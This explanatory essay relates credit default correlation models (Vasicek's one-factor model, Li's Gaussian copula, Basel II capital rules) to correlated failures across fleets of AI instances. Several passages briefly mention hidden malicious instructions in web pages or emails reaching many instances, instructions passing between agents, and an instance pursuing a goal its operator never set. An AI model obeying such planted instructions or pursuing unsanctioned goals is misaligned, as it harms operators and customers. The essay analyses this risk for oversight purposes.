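# Default correlation models before 2008 and the risk that many AI instances fail together

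## Loan pools and AI fleets: the shared problem

Default correlation measures how far borrowers' failures to pay coincide. Lenders need to estimate it because a bank that can survive bad loans spread over many years may not survive the same number in one year. Before 2008, banks, rating agencies and regulators estimated it with simple statistical models in which one random factor, representing the state of the economy, moves every borrower's chance of default together. Most of their correlation figures came from calm years. When US house prices fell, far more mortgages defaulted together than the models had predicted.

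A similar estimation problem now arises in artificial intelligence. One AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, each answering a customer, editing code or moving money, and all using the same trained parameters (weights). There is very little experience on which to base an estimate of joint failure, meaning how many copies could go wrong on the same day.

### A pool of 100 loans

A default is a borrower's failure to pay as agreed within a stated period. A loan pool is a collection of many loans that a bank places in one legal vehicle, selling claims on the payments. Structured finance, the business that grew up around such pools, ranks these claims into slices called tranches. Each tranche takes losses only after the tranches below it are used up, whereas equal shares would each carry the average risk of the loans.

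*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) describes a pool of 100 bonds, treated here as $1 loans. Each loan has a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and the lender recovers 50 cents on each default, so the pool's expected loss is $2.50. The junior tranche takes the first $6 of losses, the mezzanine tranche takes the next $6, and the senior tranche has a claim on the remaining $88. Since each default costs 50 cents, the senior tranche loses nothing until the 25th default.

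The 5 percent figure alone does not determine how likely 25 defaults are. The table shows two extreme cases, one in which the loans default independently and one in which they all default or all survive.

| Tranche | Chance of any loss, independent defaults | Expected loss, independent defaults | Chance of any loss, all default together | Expected loss, all default together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
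| Junior (first $6) | 99.4% | $2.50 | 5% | $0.30 |
| Mezzanine (next $6) | 0.15% | $0.001 | 5% | $0.30 |
| Senior (remaining $88) | about 2 in 100 billion | almost nothing | 5% | $1.90 |
| Whole pool | 99.4% | $2.50 | 5% | $2.50 |

The expected loss on the whole pool is $2.50 in both cases. Correlation doesn't change this total, but it shifts expected losses from the junior tranche to the senior one. The junior investor is better off when defaults coincide, because 95 times in 100 no loans default. The senior investor's risk of loss rises from negligible to 1 in 20.

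If defaults remain independent but each loan's chance of default doubles to 10 percent, the pool's expected loss doubles to $5, yet the senior tranche still has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of losing anything. Coval and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated the pool with correlated defaults and held the correlation fixed. Doubling the default probability cut the expected payoff by 55 percent for the junior tranche, 8 percent for the mezzanine tranche and 0.01 percent for the senior tranche. The senior tranche's rating still fell from AAA to A+, because very small differences in default risk separate the upper grades.

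To rate tranches, the rating agencies had to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together. This was unfamiliar work, because for about a century they had graded borrowers one at a time, which requires no opinion on whether others will default too. By 2007, roughly 60 percent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues, according to Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues cite. A great deal of money therefore depended on the agencies' estimates of joint default.

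A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts whose cash flow the issuer sells in tranches. The 100-loan pool is a simple CDO. Many CDOs of the 2000s held tranches of earlier mortgage pools, often the lower-rated ones that were hard to sell. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) described in its 2011 final report how CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating new demand for those lower-rated tranches.

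Slicing a second time makes the risk depend even more on whether loans default together. If a CDO holds the mezzanine tranches of 40 pools like the one above and every loan defaults independently, the chance that at least two tranches lose money is about 1 in 600, so the CDO's senior slice looks extremely safe. If all the loans default together, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all 40 tranches become worthless at once. Smaller errors also matter. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, raising the loans' default probability from 5 to 7.5 percent lowered the middle slice of such a CDO from AAA to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The losses on real mortgage CDOs after 2007 came from both this structure and bad loans.

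### Instances, fleets and failures

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task, context (the text and data it is working from) and permissions (which files, accounts and tools it can use). A fleet is all instances of one model, or of closely related models, in use over the same period.

An instance fails when it takes a harmful or badly wrong action, such as deleting a live database or paying a forged invoice. The action counts as a failure regardless of intent, whether the instance misread a date or pursued a goal its operator never set. Loan defaults are counted the same way, whether the borrower lost his job or lied about his income.

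Related models are counted in the same fleet because they also have a good deal in common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that, on current trends, a small number of similar models will probably power many AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text). It predicts that these agents will share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases, and adds that large overlaps in training data could make this worse.

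With these definitions the two subjects line up as follows.

| Credit | AI fleet |
|---|---|
| Loan | Instance |
| Loan pool | Fleet |
| Default within a stated period | Failure within a stated period |
| Share of the debt that the lender cannot recover | Severity of the harm that the operator cannot undo |
| Amount owed at the time of default | Everything the instance's permissions allow it to affect |
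| State of the economy | Shared weights, together with shared inputs or updates |
| Senior tranche | A safeguard or institution that copes with scattered failures and is in trouble only when many coincide |

The rows on severity and exposure follow *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists. Banks compute the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the fraction lost in a default and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. They calculate the probability from individual steps: if an agent takes T consequential steps, each with a small chance h of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. An agent that takes 100 such steps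 a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action each day.

The row on the economy needs care because an economy changes from month to month, whereas the weights of a given model version stay fixed. A flaw in the weights can go unnoticed until something triggers it, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions that reaches many instances at once, or a change in a tool they all use. The developer may also release an update that puts a new flaw into every copy on the same afternoon. In each case, one event raises the chance of failure across the whole fleet. It plays the role of the common factor in a credit model, which is a single random influence on all members of a pool.

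The senior tranche has several counterparts, of which insurers are the most literal. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, whose view is that insurers may absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses when an upstream AI provider fails. If a new version of a model starts inventing facts in response to a certain kind of question, it affects every company that deployed it, and all their insurers, at the same time.

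A backup copy of an agent is another counterpart, since the system fails only when both copies fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured this for two agents running on the same model. One failed on 39.4 percent of its missions and the other on 37.2 percent. Independent agents with those failure rates would fail together on 14.6 percent of missions. These two failed together on 36.3 percent, so the second agent offered almost no protection. Failures were also correlated when the agents never saw each other's output, so mistakes passed from one agent to the next cannot explain all of the correlation.

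Agents that receive the same hard task will tend to fail on it together, whichever model they run on, so shared weights do not explain all of the correlation. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tried to separate the two influences in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where three copies of one model observed the same teammate. All three were wrong together between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, depending on the model. A statistical model that contained only the difficulty of the teammate and the accuracy of the AI model predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate, so most of the association came from shared difficulty. This distinction affects estimates of how often a fleet's instances will fail together, because instances that work on unrelated tasks have less shared difficulty than three observers of one card player.

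### Ten thousand instances

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI instances, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. Its incident team can handle at most nine failures a day.

If the instances fail independently, the company should expect an average of one failure a day, and none on about 37 percent of days. The chance of ten or more on one day is a little over 1 in 10 million, so the team would be overwhelmed about once in 25,000 years and is large enough by any ordinary standard.

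Suppose instead that the instances always fail together, on one day in 10,000. Each instance still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing today, and the fleet still averages one failure a day. But the failures now come 10,000 at a time, about once in 27 years, and nine places on the incident team are useless. A customer who depends on a single instance faces the same risk either way. Only whoever has to deal with the whole fleet is worse off, like the senior investor in the loan pool.

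In a typical year the independent fleet produces about 365 failures, while the fleet that fails together has a 96 percent chance of producing none. An analyst who compared the two logs after a year would very probably conclude, wrongly, that the fleet that fails together is safer.

Real fleets presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and the intermediate cases are harder to recognise. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 instances again averages one failure a day, with nine-tenths of that average coming from isolated failures and one-tenth from a common shock that makes every instance fail at once. The shock would occur on average once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years, so a year's log would almost certainly contain only about 330 scattered failures and look like the log of an independent fleet. Yet the chance of ten or more failures on a given day is about 90 times higher than under independence,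 almost entirely because of the common shock.

Tests that score a model one task at a time have the same limitation as ratings that grade one company at a time. A developer can use such tests to establish the 1 in 10,000 failure rate, and may even halve it, without learning whether the instances in its fleet will fail independently or together.

### Which errors would recur?

Credit modellers faced this problem with decades of data and a strong commercial interest in the answer, and they still got mortgages badly wrong. Some of their errors may have been peculiar to housing finance. Others may come from trying to infer the risk of rare joint failures from a record that contains few or none of them, and those would be hard for anyone to avoid, including someone estimating the risk of an AI fleet.

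There are few explicit comparisons between credit models and AI failures, and almost all date from 2026. Nagaraj and Lee apply the banking concepts to AI most fully, but they describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) estimates correlation directly in scenarios where AI agents trade in financial markets. It removes the part of each agent's action that the observable state of the market explains, then correlates the remainder between pairs of models. According to the paper, it is unknown whether the same structure exists outside financial markets.

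*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) goes furthest in borrowing the tools. It proposes using copulas, formulas that join separate probabilities into one joint distribution, to model AI losses that hit many customers at once. It acknowledges that nobody has enough historical loss data to fit the extreme end of such a distribution directly, and proposes using data from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases instead. It is hard to say how closely these events resemble correlated AI failures.

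In the most direct test so far, Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) applied a standard credit model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, to the answers of 67 language models. Chen measured the co-failure rate β, the share of cases in which every member of a group fails. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2 percent of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate that the credit model predicted from the correlations between pairs. That is only 17 problems, and the 67 were different models from 21 providers, so the result can't be assumed to hold for copies of one model. Chen compares the gap to a familiar one in CDO pricing, where the correlation that fits ordinary losses is too low for extreme ones.

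## The one-factor model of joint default

Real loan pools fall somewhere between independent defaults and every borrower defaulting at once, and lenders need to estimate where. The standard method before 2008 was a model with a single correlation parameter, which the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek developed between 1987 and 1991. The model grew out of a venture to have banks swap some of their loans for shares in a much larger pool. To agree on terms, the banks would have needed to estimate how many loans in that pool might default together.

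In *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace the model's history through 114 interviews with people in the market. They report that Vasicek had almost no direct data on joint defaults. He used the standard model of how asset values move and linked the borrowers through the multivariate normal distribution, the most familiar form of correlation in mathematics, although no record of defaults had shown that this was the right choice.

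### From one borrower to many

Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, starts with a single company, which defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. He rescales the asset value into a variable X with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. X is hidden because a default record shows only whether the borrower paid.

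Let N(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and let N⁻¹ be its inverse, which turns a probability back into a value of x. A borrower with default probability p defaults when X falls below N⁻¹(p). If p is 1 percent, this threshold is −2.33.

To connect the borrowers, Vasicek splits each one's X into two parts:

X = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·ε

M is a common factor shared by every borrower, such as the state of the economy, and ε is the borrower's own luck, drawn separately for each. Both are standard normal variables. The square roots keep the variance of X at ρ + (1−ρ) = 1, so changing ρ leaves each borrower's default probability at p. Any two borrowers share only the term √ρ·M, so the correlation between their hidden variables is ρ, called the asset correlation. At ρ = 0 the borrowers are independent, and at ρ = 1 they all have the same X, so borrowers with the same threshold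 default together or not at all.

The useful step comes next. Suppose M has already taken its value, so that everyone knows how the economy turned out. Only the separate ε terms remain uncertain, and these are independent. A borrower defaults if √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·ε is below N⁻¹(p). Solving for ε gives the default probability in that state of the economy:

p(M) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ) )

For a given M, the loans in the pool therefore default independently, each with probability p(M), and the binomial formula gives the chance of any number of defaults. Averaging that chance over all values of M, weighted by the normal curve, gives the chance when the state of the economy is unknown. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) gives this average as an integral for a pool of any size.

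The following table applies the formula to loans with p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.15.

| Value of M | Chance of a worse M | Default probability of each loan |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 98% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.58% |
| −1 | 16% | 1.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| −3.09 | 0.1% | 11.0% |

By construction, the default probability averages 1 percent across all values of M. At the median value of M it is lower, 0.58 percent, because a few very bad periods account for much of the average.

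### The loss on a very large pool

In a very large pool of equal loans, the borrowers' individual luck cancels out. By the law of large numbers, the share of loans that default settles at p(M), so the only remaining uncertainty is M itself. The probability that the share of defaults stays at or below x is then

P(L ≤ x) = N( (√(1−ρ)·N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ )

A lender usually wants the reverse calculation, which starts from a level of safety and finds the loss to prepare for. Vasicek gives the example of a lender that wants its own notes to have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of default, roughly the standard for an Aa rating. It needs enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst 0.1 percent of cases. Putting the corresponding value of M, −3.09, into the formula for p(M) gives the 99.9 percent quantile:

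L(99.9%) = N( (N⁻¹(p) + √ρ·N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−ρ) )

For p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.15, the numerator is −2.3263 + 0.3873 × 3.0902 = −1.1295. Dividing by √0.85 = 0.9220 gives −1.2251, and N(−1.2251) is 11.0 percent. So in one period out of 1,000, at least 11 percent of the loans default, although the average is 1 percent. The same calculation gives 4.7 percent at ρ = 0.05 and 22.4 percent at ρ = 0.30. These figures are the shares of loans that default, before the lender recovers anything. Regulators later built this formula into bank capital rules and set the values of ρ themselves.

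The losses are also strongly skewed, even though the hidden variables are normal. In Vasicek's example with p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.4, the standard deviation of the loss is 2.77 percent of the pool. To meet the 1 in 1,000 standard, the lender would need capital of 3.1 standard deviations if losses were normally distributed, but it needs 11.0 under his distribution.

Smaller pools are slightly riskier because the risks specific to each loan do not fully average out. Vasicek accounts for this by raising ρ a little in the large-pool formula. For 100 equal loans with ρ = 0.15, his adjustment raises the correlation to 0.1585 and the 99.9th-percentile loss from 11.0 to about 11.6 percent.

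### What the model gets right

Users of the model treated defaults as correlated, although later criticism can give the impression that they assumed independence. The difference between the two assumptions is large. In Wilson (1998), a $100 portfolio of 250 equal and independent credits, each with a 1 percent default probability, has a loss with a standard deviation of $0.63. Spreading the same $100 over more such loans would push this figure toward zero.

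With ρ = 0.15, the same 250 loans have a standard deviation of about $1.40. Adding more loans lowers this toward $1.26 but never below it, because the loans share a risk that diversification can't remove. However many loans the pool holds, its losses vary at least as much as those of a pool of 63 independent loans.

The same holds for the company with 10,000 AI instances and an incident team that can handle nine failures a day. Nobody knows the right ρ for such a fleet, so this illustration reuses the value of 0.15 from the loan example. The fleet still averages one failure a day, but ten or more failures now occur on about one day in 64, instead of once in 25,000 years if failures were independent. The share of days with no failures also rises, from 37 percent to about 65 percent.

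Chen's test on 67 language models is another reason not to dismiss the approach. The credit model underestimated their joint errors, but assuming independence would have underestimated them far more. If each model had been wrong on half the problems, independently of the others, all 67 would have been wrong together about once in 10²⁰ problems.

### Asset correlation and default correlation

The asset correlation ρ describes hidden variables, whereas the records that lenders keep consist of defaults and non-defaults. The correlation between those yes-or-no events is the default correlation. For two borrowers with the same default probability p, it is

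(probability that both default − p²) / (p·(1−p))

With p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.15, the chance that both default is 0.0258 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if they were independent. Dividing the difference by p(1 − p), which is 0.0099, gives a default correlation of 0.016, about a tenth of the asset correlation.

| Asset correlation ρ | Chance that two given loans both default (p = 1%) | Default correlation |
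|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 7,100 | 0.004 |
| 0.15 | about 1 in 3,900 | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | about 1 in 1,800 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

The default correlation is much smaller than the correlation between the hidden variables because most of the movement in those variables happens far above the default threshold. If two companies both have a mediocre year but neither defaults, a record of defaults won't show that they declined together.

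An analyst who confused the two numbers and entered a measured default correlation of 0.016 in the loss formula as ρ would get a 99.9th-percentile loss of 2.5 percent instead of 11.0 percent.

The gap is even wider for rare failures. If two AI instances each fail on 1 day in 10,000 and their hidden variables have a correlation of 0.15, the correlation between their failures is about 0.0007. Even a correlation this close to zero makes the two instances fail on the same day about eight times as often as independent ones would. Across a fleet of 10,000, it is enough to produce the figure of one day in 64 given above.

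Default correlation also cannot reach 1 when members have different failure rates. Tzani and Polychronakos (2009), in *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage*, derive the upper limit, which is 0.38 for default probabilities of 0.6 percent and 4 percent. Even if the asset correlation is 100 percent, the riskier borrower must sometimes default alone. A low default correlation can therefore reflect a difference in quality or a lack of common risk.

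### Li's default times

Vasicek's model covers one period and does not include the timing of defaults within it. This was a problem for traders, whose contracts often ran for five or ten years and paid out according to the date of default. David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training, found a solution in research on couples. Insurers had traditionally priced joint annuities as if a husband and wife died independently, although the death of one spouse was known to raise the other's risk of dying. Actuaries whom Li knew had used a copula to account for this.

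Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treats a company's default like a person's death. Each company has a "time-until-default" with its own distribution, and a copula combines these distributions into a joint one. The method separates how likely each company is to default by a given date from how much the defaults tend to coincide.

Market prices can be used to estimate default probabilities only for individual companies. In one of Li's examples, a company's debt pays 3 percentage points a year above the interbank rate, and lenders would recover half their money in a default. This implies a default probability of roughly 6 percent a year. Li preferred such estimates to the rating agencies' historical default rates partly because the agencies reacted more slowly than the market. Bond prices also reflect what investors demand for bearing risk, so these estimates are not ordinary forecasts.

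Li's paper used the asset correlation from CreditMetrics, a system that J.P. Morgan had released in 1997 to measure the credit risk of portfolios. Inferring correlation from market prices became practical only in 2003 and 2004, when banks created standardised tranches that traded regularly. Traders could then solve the model for the ρ that matched each tranche's price.

Li's simulation works in three steps:

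1. Draw a set of normal variables, one for each company, with the chosen asset correlations.
2. Convert each draw to a probability with N. A draw of −1, for example, becomes 15.9 percent.
3. Find the date by which the company's default probability reaches that figure. With a constant default rate of 10 percent a year, 15.9 percent corresponds to 1.73 years.

Over a fixed period, Li's model is the same as Vasicek's if its normal draws have the form √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·ε. A company defaults within five years exactly when its draw falls below N⁻¹ of its five-year default probability. This is Vasicek's threshold rule, so every combination of defaults and survivals has the same probability in both models. Li proves the equivalence for CreditMetrics, which had been using a Gaussian copula without calling it one. His contribution was to model when each company defaults.

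In one of his examples, a contract pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. The contract is worth about 58 cents if defaults are independent and about 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. The seller benefits from correlation, as the junior investor in a loan pool does.

Li's method draws the common factor once for the entire life of the contract, so it can't represent an economy that improves and then deteriorates. In an interview with Puccetti and Scherer (2018), *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*, Li recalled that modellers with a background in interest rates complained about this lack of dynamics. Most of the replacements they proposed never found wide acceptance.

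### Why traders adopted it

Li had first tried a model in which each company's default rate moved randomly over time. He told Puccetti and Scherer that he could not make it fit the market, that it took enormous computing power, and that traders disliked models with many parameters. The Gaussian copula needed only one correlation figure, and anyone who knew CreditMetrics already understood the model.

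Speed mattered even more once banks began to sell synthetic CDO tranches, contracts that imitated the payments on a tranche without the bank owning the underlying loans. To protect itself, the bank bought and sold credit default swaps, a form of insurance on individual companies' debt, and it often had to adjust these positions every day. For each adjustment, it needed to know how the tranche's value responded to every company in the pool. At one bank that MacKenzie and Spears describe, simulating this took more than forty hours. Some banks in the City of London lacked the electricity and cooling to add more computers.

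A single common factor removed most of this work. Once M is fixed, the defaults are independent, so a program can build the loss distribution one company at a time. Andersen and Sidenius (2004) set out the rule in *Extensions to the Gaussian Copula*. If every default costs one unit, the chance of K losses after adding a company is the chance of K−1 losses before times the company's probability of default, plus the chance of K losses before times its probability of survival. The program repeats this for a range of values of M and averages the results, without generating random scenarios.

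Rating agencies had less need for speed because they analysed each CDO only once or a few times. When Standard & Poor's introduced its simulation model in 2001, running 100,000 scenarios took about two and a half minutes on a personal computer. The pressure for a fast one-factor version came mainly from traders, who needed a model that finished overnight, even if a slower one was better.

### The assumptions, and what they would mean for a fleet

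Anyone who applies the one-factor model to AI instances also adopts its assumptions. Some of these look harmless for copies of one AI model, but others look worse than they were for loans.

The model has one common factor. Economies have many, including regions, industries and interest rates, but the simplification can still work. Vasicek compared his formula with a simulation of a real bank portfolio that used fourteen common factors, and the formula fitted the tail of the loss distribution reasonably well. In a fleet of AI instances, one factor would have to represent a flaw in the weights, a malicious web page and a broken software tool, which do not all affect the same instances. Hidden instructions in emails, for example, threaten only the instances that read email, so a single average correlation would understate the danger to that group and overstate it for the rest.

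All the random variables are normal, so extreme values of the common factor are very rare. For the fleet of 10,000 with ρ = 0.15, the chance under the model that half the instances fail on the same day is below 1 in 10²¹. A faulty update sent to every copy could cause such a failure, and any reasonable estimate of the chance of a faulty update would be far higher. The normal distribution also lacks tail dependence, meaning the link between two variables fades as their values become more extreme.

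The model keeps the correlation ρ constant, whatever the state of the economy. Andersen and Sidenius point to well-known evidence that share prices, and so presumably company assets, move together more in falling markets than in rising ones. The prices of different tranches on the same pool also implied different values of ρ. Tzani and Polychronakos describe how, by early 2008, the prices of the safest tranches required a correlation above 100 percent. They argue that this showed an inconsistency in the market prices, because all copula models of this kind give the same answer at 100 percent. For a fleet of AI instances, a constant ρ would mean that the instances are as similar under stress as on ordinary days, which could easily be wrong. Instances that usually handle unrelated requests may all receive the same unusual one after a major news event, or fall back on the same emergency procedure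 when a service goes down.

Vasicek's large-pool formula assumes that all loans have the same size and default probability. It still holds for loans of different sizes as long as a few loans don't dominate the pool. In his example of a bank portfolio, the largest of 479 loans made up 8.7 percent of the total. For practical work, both J.P. Morgan and KMV, Vasicek's own firm, dropped the assumption of equal default probabilities. Copies of one AI model are more alike than any two borrowers, but they can have very different permissions. If one instance controls the payment system and thousands of others draft replies to customers, the total harm depends heavily on that one instance, and the law of large numbers does little to make it predictable.

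Standard versions of the model also fix in advance how much the lender recovers after a default. Andersen and Sidenius object that recoveries tend to be low in years when defaults are numerous. The harm per AI failure also seems likely to rise with the number of failures, because an operator who can reverse one mistaken payment within an hour may be unable to reverse 5,000 before the money is gone.

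The model takes the default probability p as an input and assumes it is correct. Kupiec's *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk* explicitly assumes that p is fixed and known. If p is uncertain, that uncertainty acts as a common factor. Suppose that all instances have the same true failure rate, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent, and that they otherwise fail independently. To someone who does not know which rate is true, failures have a correlation of about 0.0025, as much as an asset correlation of roughly 0.03 would produce. This matters more for a fleet of AI instances than for a mixed loan pool, because a mistake in testing one model version applies to all its copies. There is also no counterpart to the bond prices that Li used, because no market quotes a daily price for the failure of an AI instance.

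Finally, the model has no contagion. Once M is known, one borrower's default does not change the chances of any other defaulting. In reality, a failing company can bring down its suppliers and lenders, and *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2006) tests whether such effects are absent from corporate default data. AI instances often work in sequence, with one using what another has written, so a false statement or a malicious instruction can travel between them. A higher ρ can imitate some of this, but correlation has no direction. Li said in his interview that a wife's death affects her husband's survival much more than his death affects hers, which a single correlation figure cannot express. Similarly, if an agent assigns work to fifty others, its failure can spoil all their work, while a failure by one of them may spoil only a fiftieth of the result.

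## Fixed correlations in the Basel capital rules

Traders could choose any correlation for the one-factor model, but regulators wrote fixed correlations into the rules on bank capital. Capital is the money from shareholders and some long-term creditors that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from several countries, drafts the rules, and each country adopts them in its own regulations.

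The committee's first accord, in 1988, required capital of 8 percent on every commercial loan, regardless of the borrower's credit quality. Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, describes how banks responded by moving safe loans off their balance sheets and keeping the risky ones. The second accord, Basel II, issued in June 2004, tied the capital requirement to the risk of each loan. Banks with supervisory approval could estimate default probabilities themselves, and those using the advanced version could also estimate the loss in a default and the amount owed. Supervisors set the correlation and the level of safety.

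### The capital formula

For each dollar of a home mortgage, the required capital K is

K = LGD × [ N( (N⁻¹(p) + √ρ·N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−ρ) ) − p ]

- **p** is the bank's estimate of the average chance of default within a year.
- **The N(…) term** is Vasicek's 99.9th-percentile formula, which converts p into the default probability in a very bad year.
- **Subtracting p** removes the expected loss, which banks are supposed to cover from provisions and income.
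- **LGD**, the loss given default, is the fraction of the debt that the lender fails to recover. Banks have to estimate it for a downturn, when collateral may be worth less.

For a $200,000 mortgage with p = 1 percent, LGD = 25 percent and ρ = 0.15, the default probability in the bad year is 11.0 percent. K is therefore 0.25 × (11.0 − 1.0), or about 2.5 percent, and the bank needs about $5,000 of capital. Under the 1988 rules it needed $8,000, because qualifying mortgages carried half the charge on commercial loans. To slow such reductions, the accord, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), set temporary floors on total capital. These fell from 95 to 90 and then 80 percent of an amount based on the 1988 rules.

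Loans to companies, banks and governments also carry a maturity adjustment, because a borrower's credit has more time to deteriorate over a long loan. At p = 1 percent, a five-year company loan needs about 69 percent more capital than a one-year loan.

The 99.9 percent level means that losses should exceed a bank's capital once in a thousand years on average. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) says the Committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model. The margin is smaller if the assumed ρ is too low. Suppose a bank prepares for the 11.0 percent default rate that follows from ρ = 0.15, but the true value is 0.30. Defaults will then exceed that rate about once in 114 years.

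### Why the charges add up

The committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, a property called portfolio invariance. A supervisor could then add up the charges without modelling each bank's whole portfolio, a task the committee thought too complex for most banks and supervisors. The requirement is unusual because a portfolio model is normally used to show how a loan's risk depends on what else the bank holds.

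Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve, proved that the property holds only if every loan is a negligible share of the portfolio and a single common factor accounts for all the correlation between borrowers.

When both conditions hold, every loan faces the same bad year, when the common factor takes its 1-in-1,000 value. Each loan's expected loss in that year depends on its own p, LGD and ρ. With many small loans, individual luck averages out, so the bank's total loss is the sum of those expected losses. A new loan adds its own expected loss to the total, whatever is already in the portfolio.

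Capital charges can't be set loan by loan if defaults depend on a second common factor. In Gordy's example, a bank with only American loans merges with another bank. The merged bank needs the sum of the two capital requirements if the other bank's loans are also American, but less if they are European, because the worst year for American borrowers need not be the worst for Europeans. The right charge for a European loan therefore depends on how many American loans the bank holds.

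The committee chose the one-factor model because it needed capital charges that could be summed across loans, and it said in its explanatory note that the choice did not reflect a general preference for that model. Gordy called the single-factor assumption "empirically untenable" but unavoidable for rules of this kind. He thought it acceptable for near-term reforms, partly because many banks that used portfolio models made the same assumption.

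He was less worried about portfolios with a finite number of loans, for which a correction exists. One of his test portfolios had 600 loans of very different sizes, with the largest tenth making up about 40 percent of the total. Its losses were about as variable as those of 219 equal loans. At the 99.9 percent level it needed capital of 7.87 percent, compared with 7.26 percent if the risks specific to each loan had averaged out completely. His correction accounted for almost all of the difference.

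### The prescribed correlations

The values of ρ differ by type of loan. The last column of this table shows the formula's result for each type at the same 1 percent default probability.

| Type of loan | Prescribed ρ | Default rate in the 1-in-1,000 year (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages | 0.15 | 11.0% |
| Revolving retail credit, such as credit cards | 0.04 | 4.1% |
| Other retail loans | 0.03 to 0.16 (0.12 at p = 1%) | 9.1% |
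| Companies, banks and governments | 0.12 to 0.24 (0.19 at p = 1%) | 14.0% |

For companies, ρ falls as the default probability rises:

ρ = 0.24·e^(−50p) + 0.12·(1 − e^(−50p))

This formula leaves out a divisor that is almost exactly 1. The correlation is 0.23 for a company with a default probability of 0.1 percent and 0.13 for one with a default probability of 5 percent. The rules lower the correlation for companies with annual sales below €50 million, and the reduction reaches 0.04 at €5 million.

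The Basel Committee derived the company values from default records held by supervisors in the G10 group of rich countries. It argues that correlation falls as default probability rises because weak companies tend to fail for reasons of their own, while strong ones fail mainly when the economy does badly. The evidence for this decline is mixed. Gordy found no strong relationship between default probability and asset correlation when fitting a model of this type to rating-agency data. Lopez (2002), in *The Empirical Relationship between Average Asset Correlation, Firm Probability of Default*, did find the decline, according to a later survey of the literature. The committee itself described the evidence on company size as not completely conclusive.

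To set the retail values of ρ, the committee collected the amounts of capital that large international banks were already assigning to their retail loans and looked for the ρ that would make the Basel formula produce similar amounts. It then looked for the ρ that would match the year-to-year variation in supervisors' records of past losses. The banks' own models therefore helped determine the correlations later used to set their capital requirements.

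The mortgage figure of 0.15 also includes the effect of mortgages' long maturities. The committee did not have enough retail data to estimate a separate maturity adjustment, so it left this effect inside ρ. This is one reason 0.15 is high compared with the figure for credit cards. The other is that mortgage losses depend heavily on house prices and the wider economy. A study that estimates ρ from one-year default rates therefore measures something narrower than the regulatory 0.15.

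### How well 0.15 fits US mortgages

Calem and Follain published the Federal Reserve's supporting research in *The Asset-Correlation Parameter in Basel II for Mortgages on Single-Family Residences* (2003). They simulated mortgage losses along 15,000 paths for house prices and interest rates, drawn from US records for 1982 to 2000. For each kind of loan, they solved for the asset correlation ρ at which the Basel formula gave the same capital as the simulation. These values ranged from 0.122 to 0.161.

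Estimates from other data differed. When mortgage insurers re-estimated the model on their own records, almost all of them for loans with small down payments, the implied ρ was consistently above 0.20. A working group of the Risk Management Association, an industry body, surveyed its members and recommended 0.06 to 0.10. Calem and Follain had not fully worked out why this range was so much lower.

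Their model covered newly issued, thirty-year, fixed-rate loans to borrowers with good credit. It left out adjustable-rate mortgages and home-equity loans, and it represented subprime borrowers only through low credit scores. It also assumed the bank lent nationwide. A nationwide lender needed only 41 to 63 percent as much capital as one that lent in a single region.

The same method converts the regional results into correlations. For a loan covering 90 percent of the house price, made to a borrower with a weak credit score of 620, the Federal Reserve model's capital figures imply a ρ of about 0.14 in the national portfolio and nearly 0.30 in the regional one, assuming the same default probability and LGD in both. The regional figure is roughly twice the correlation the rules prescribed.

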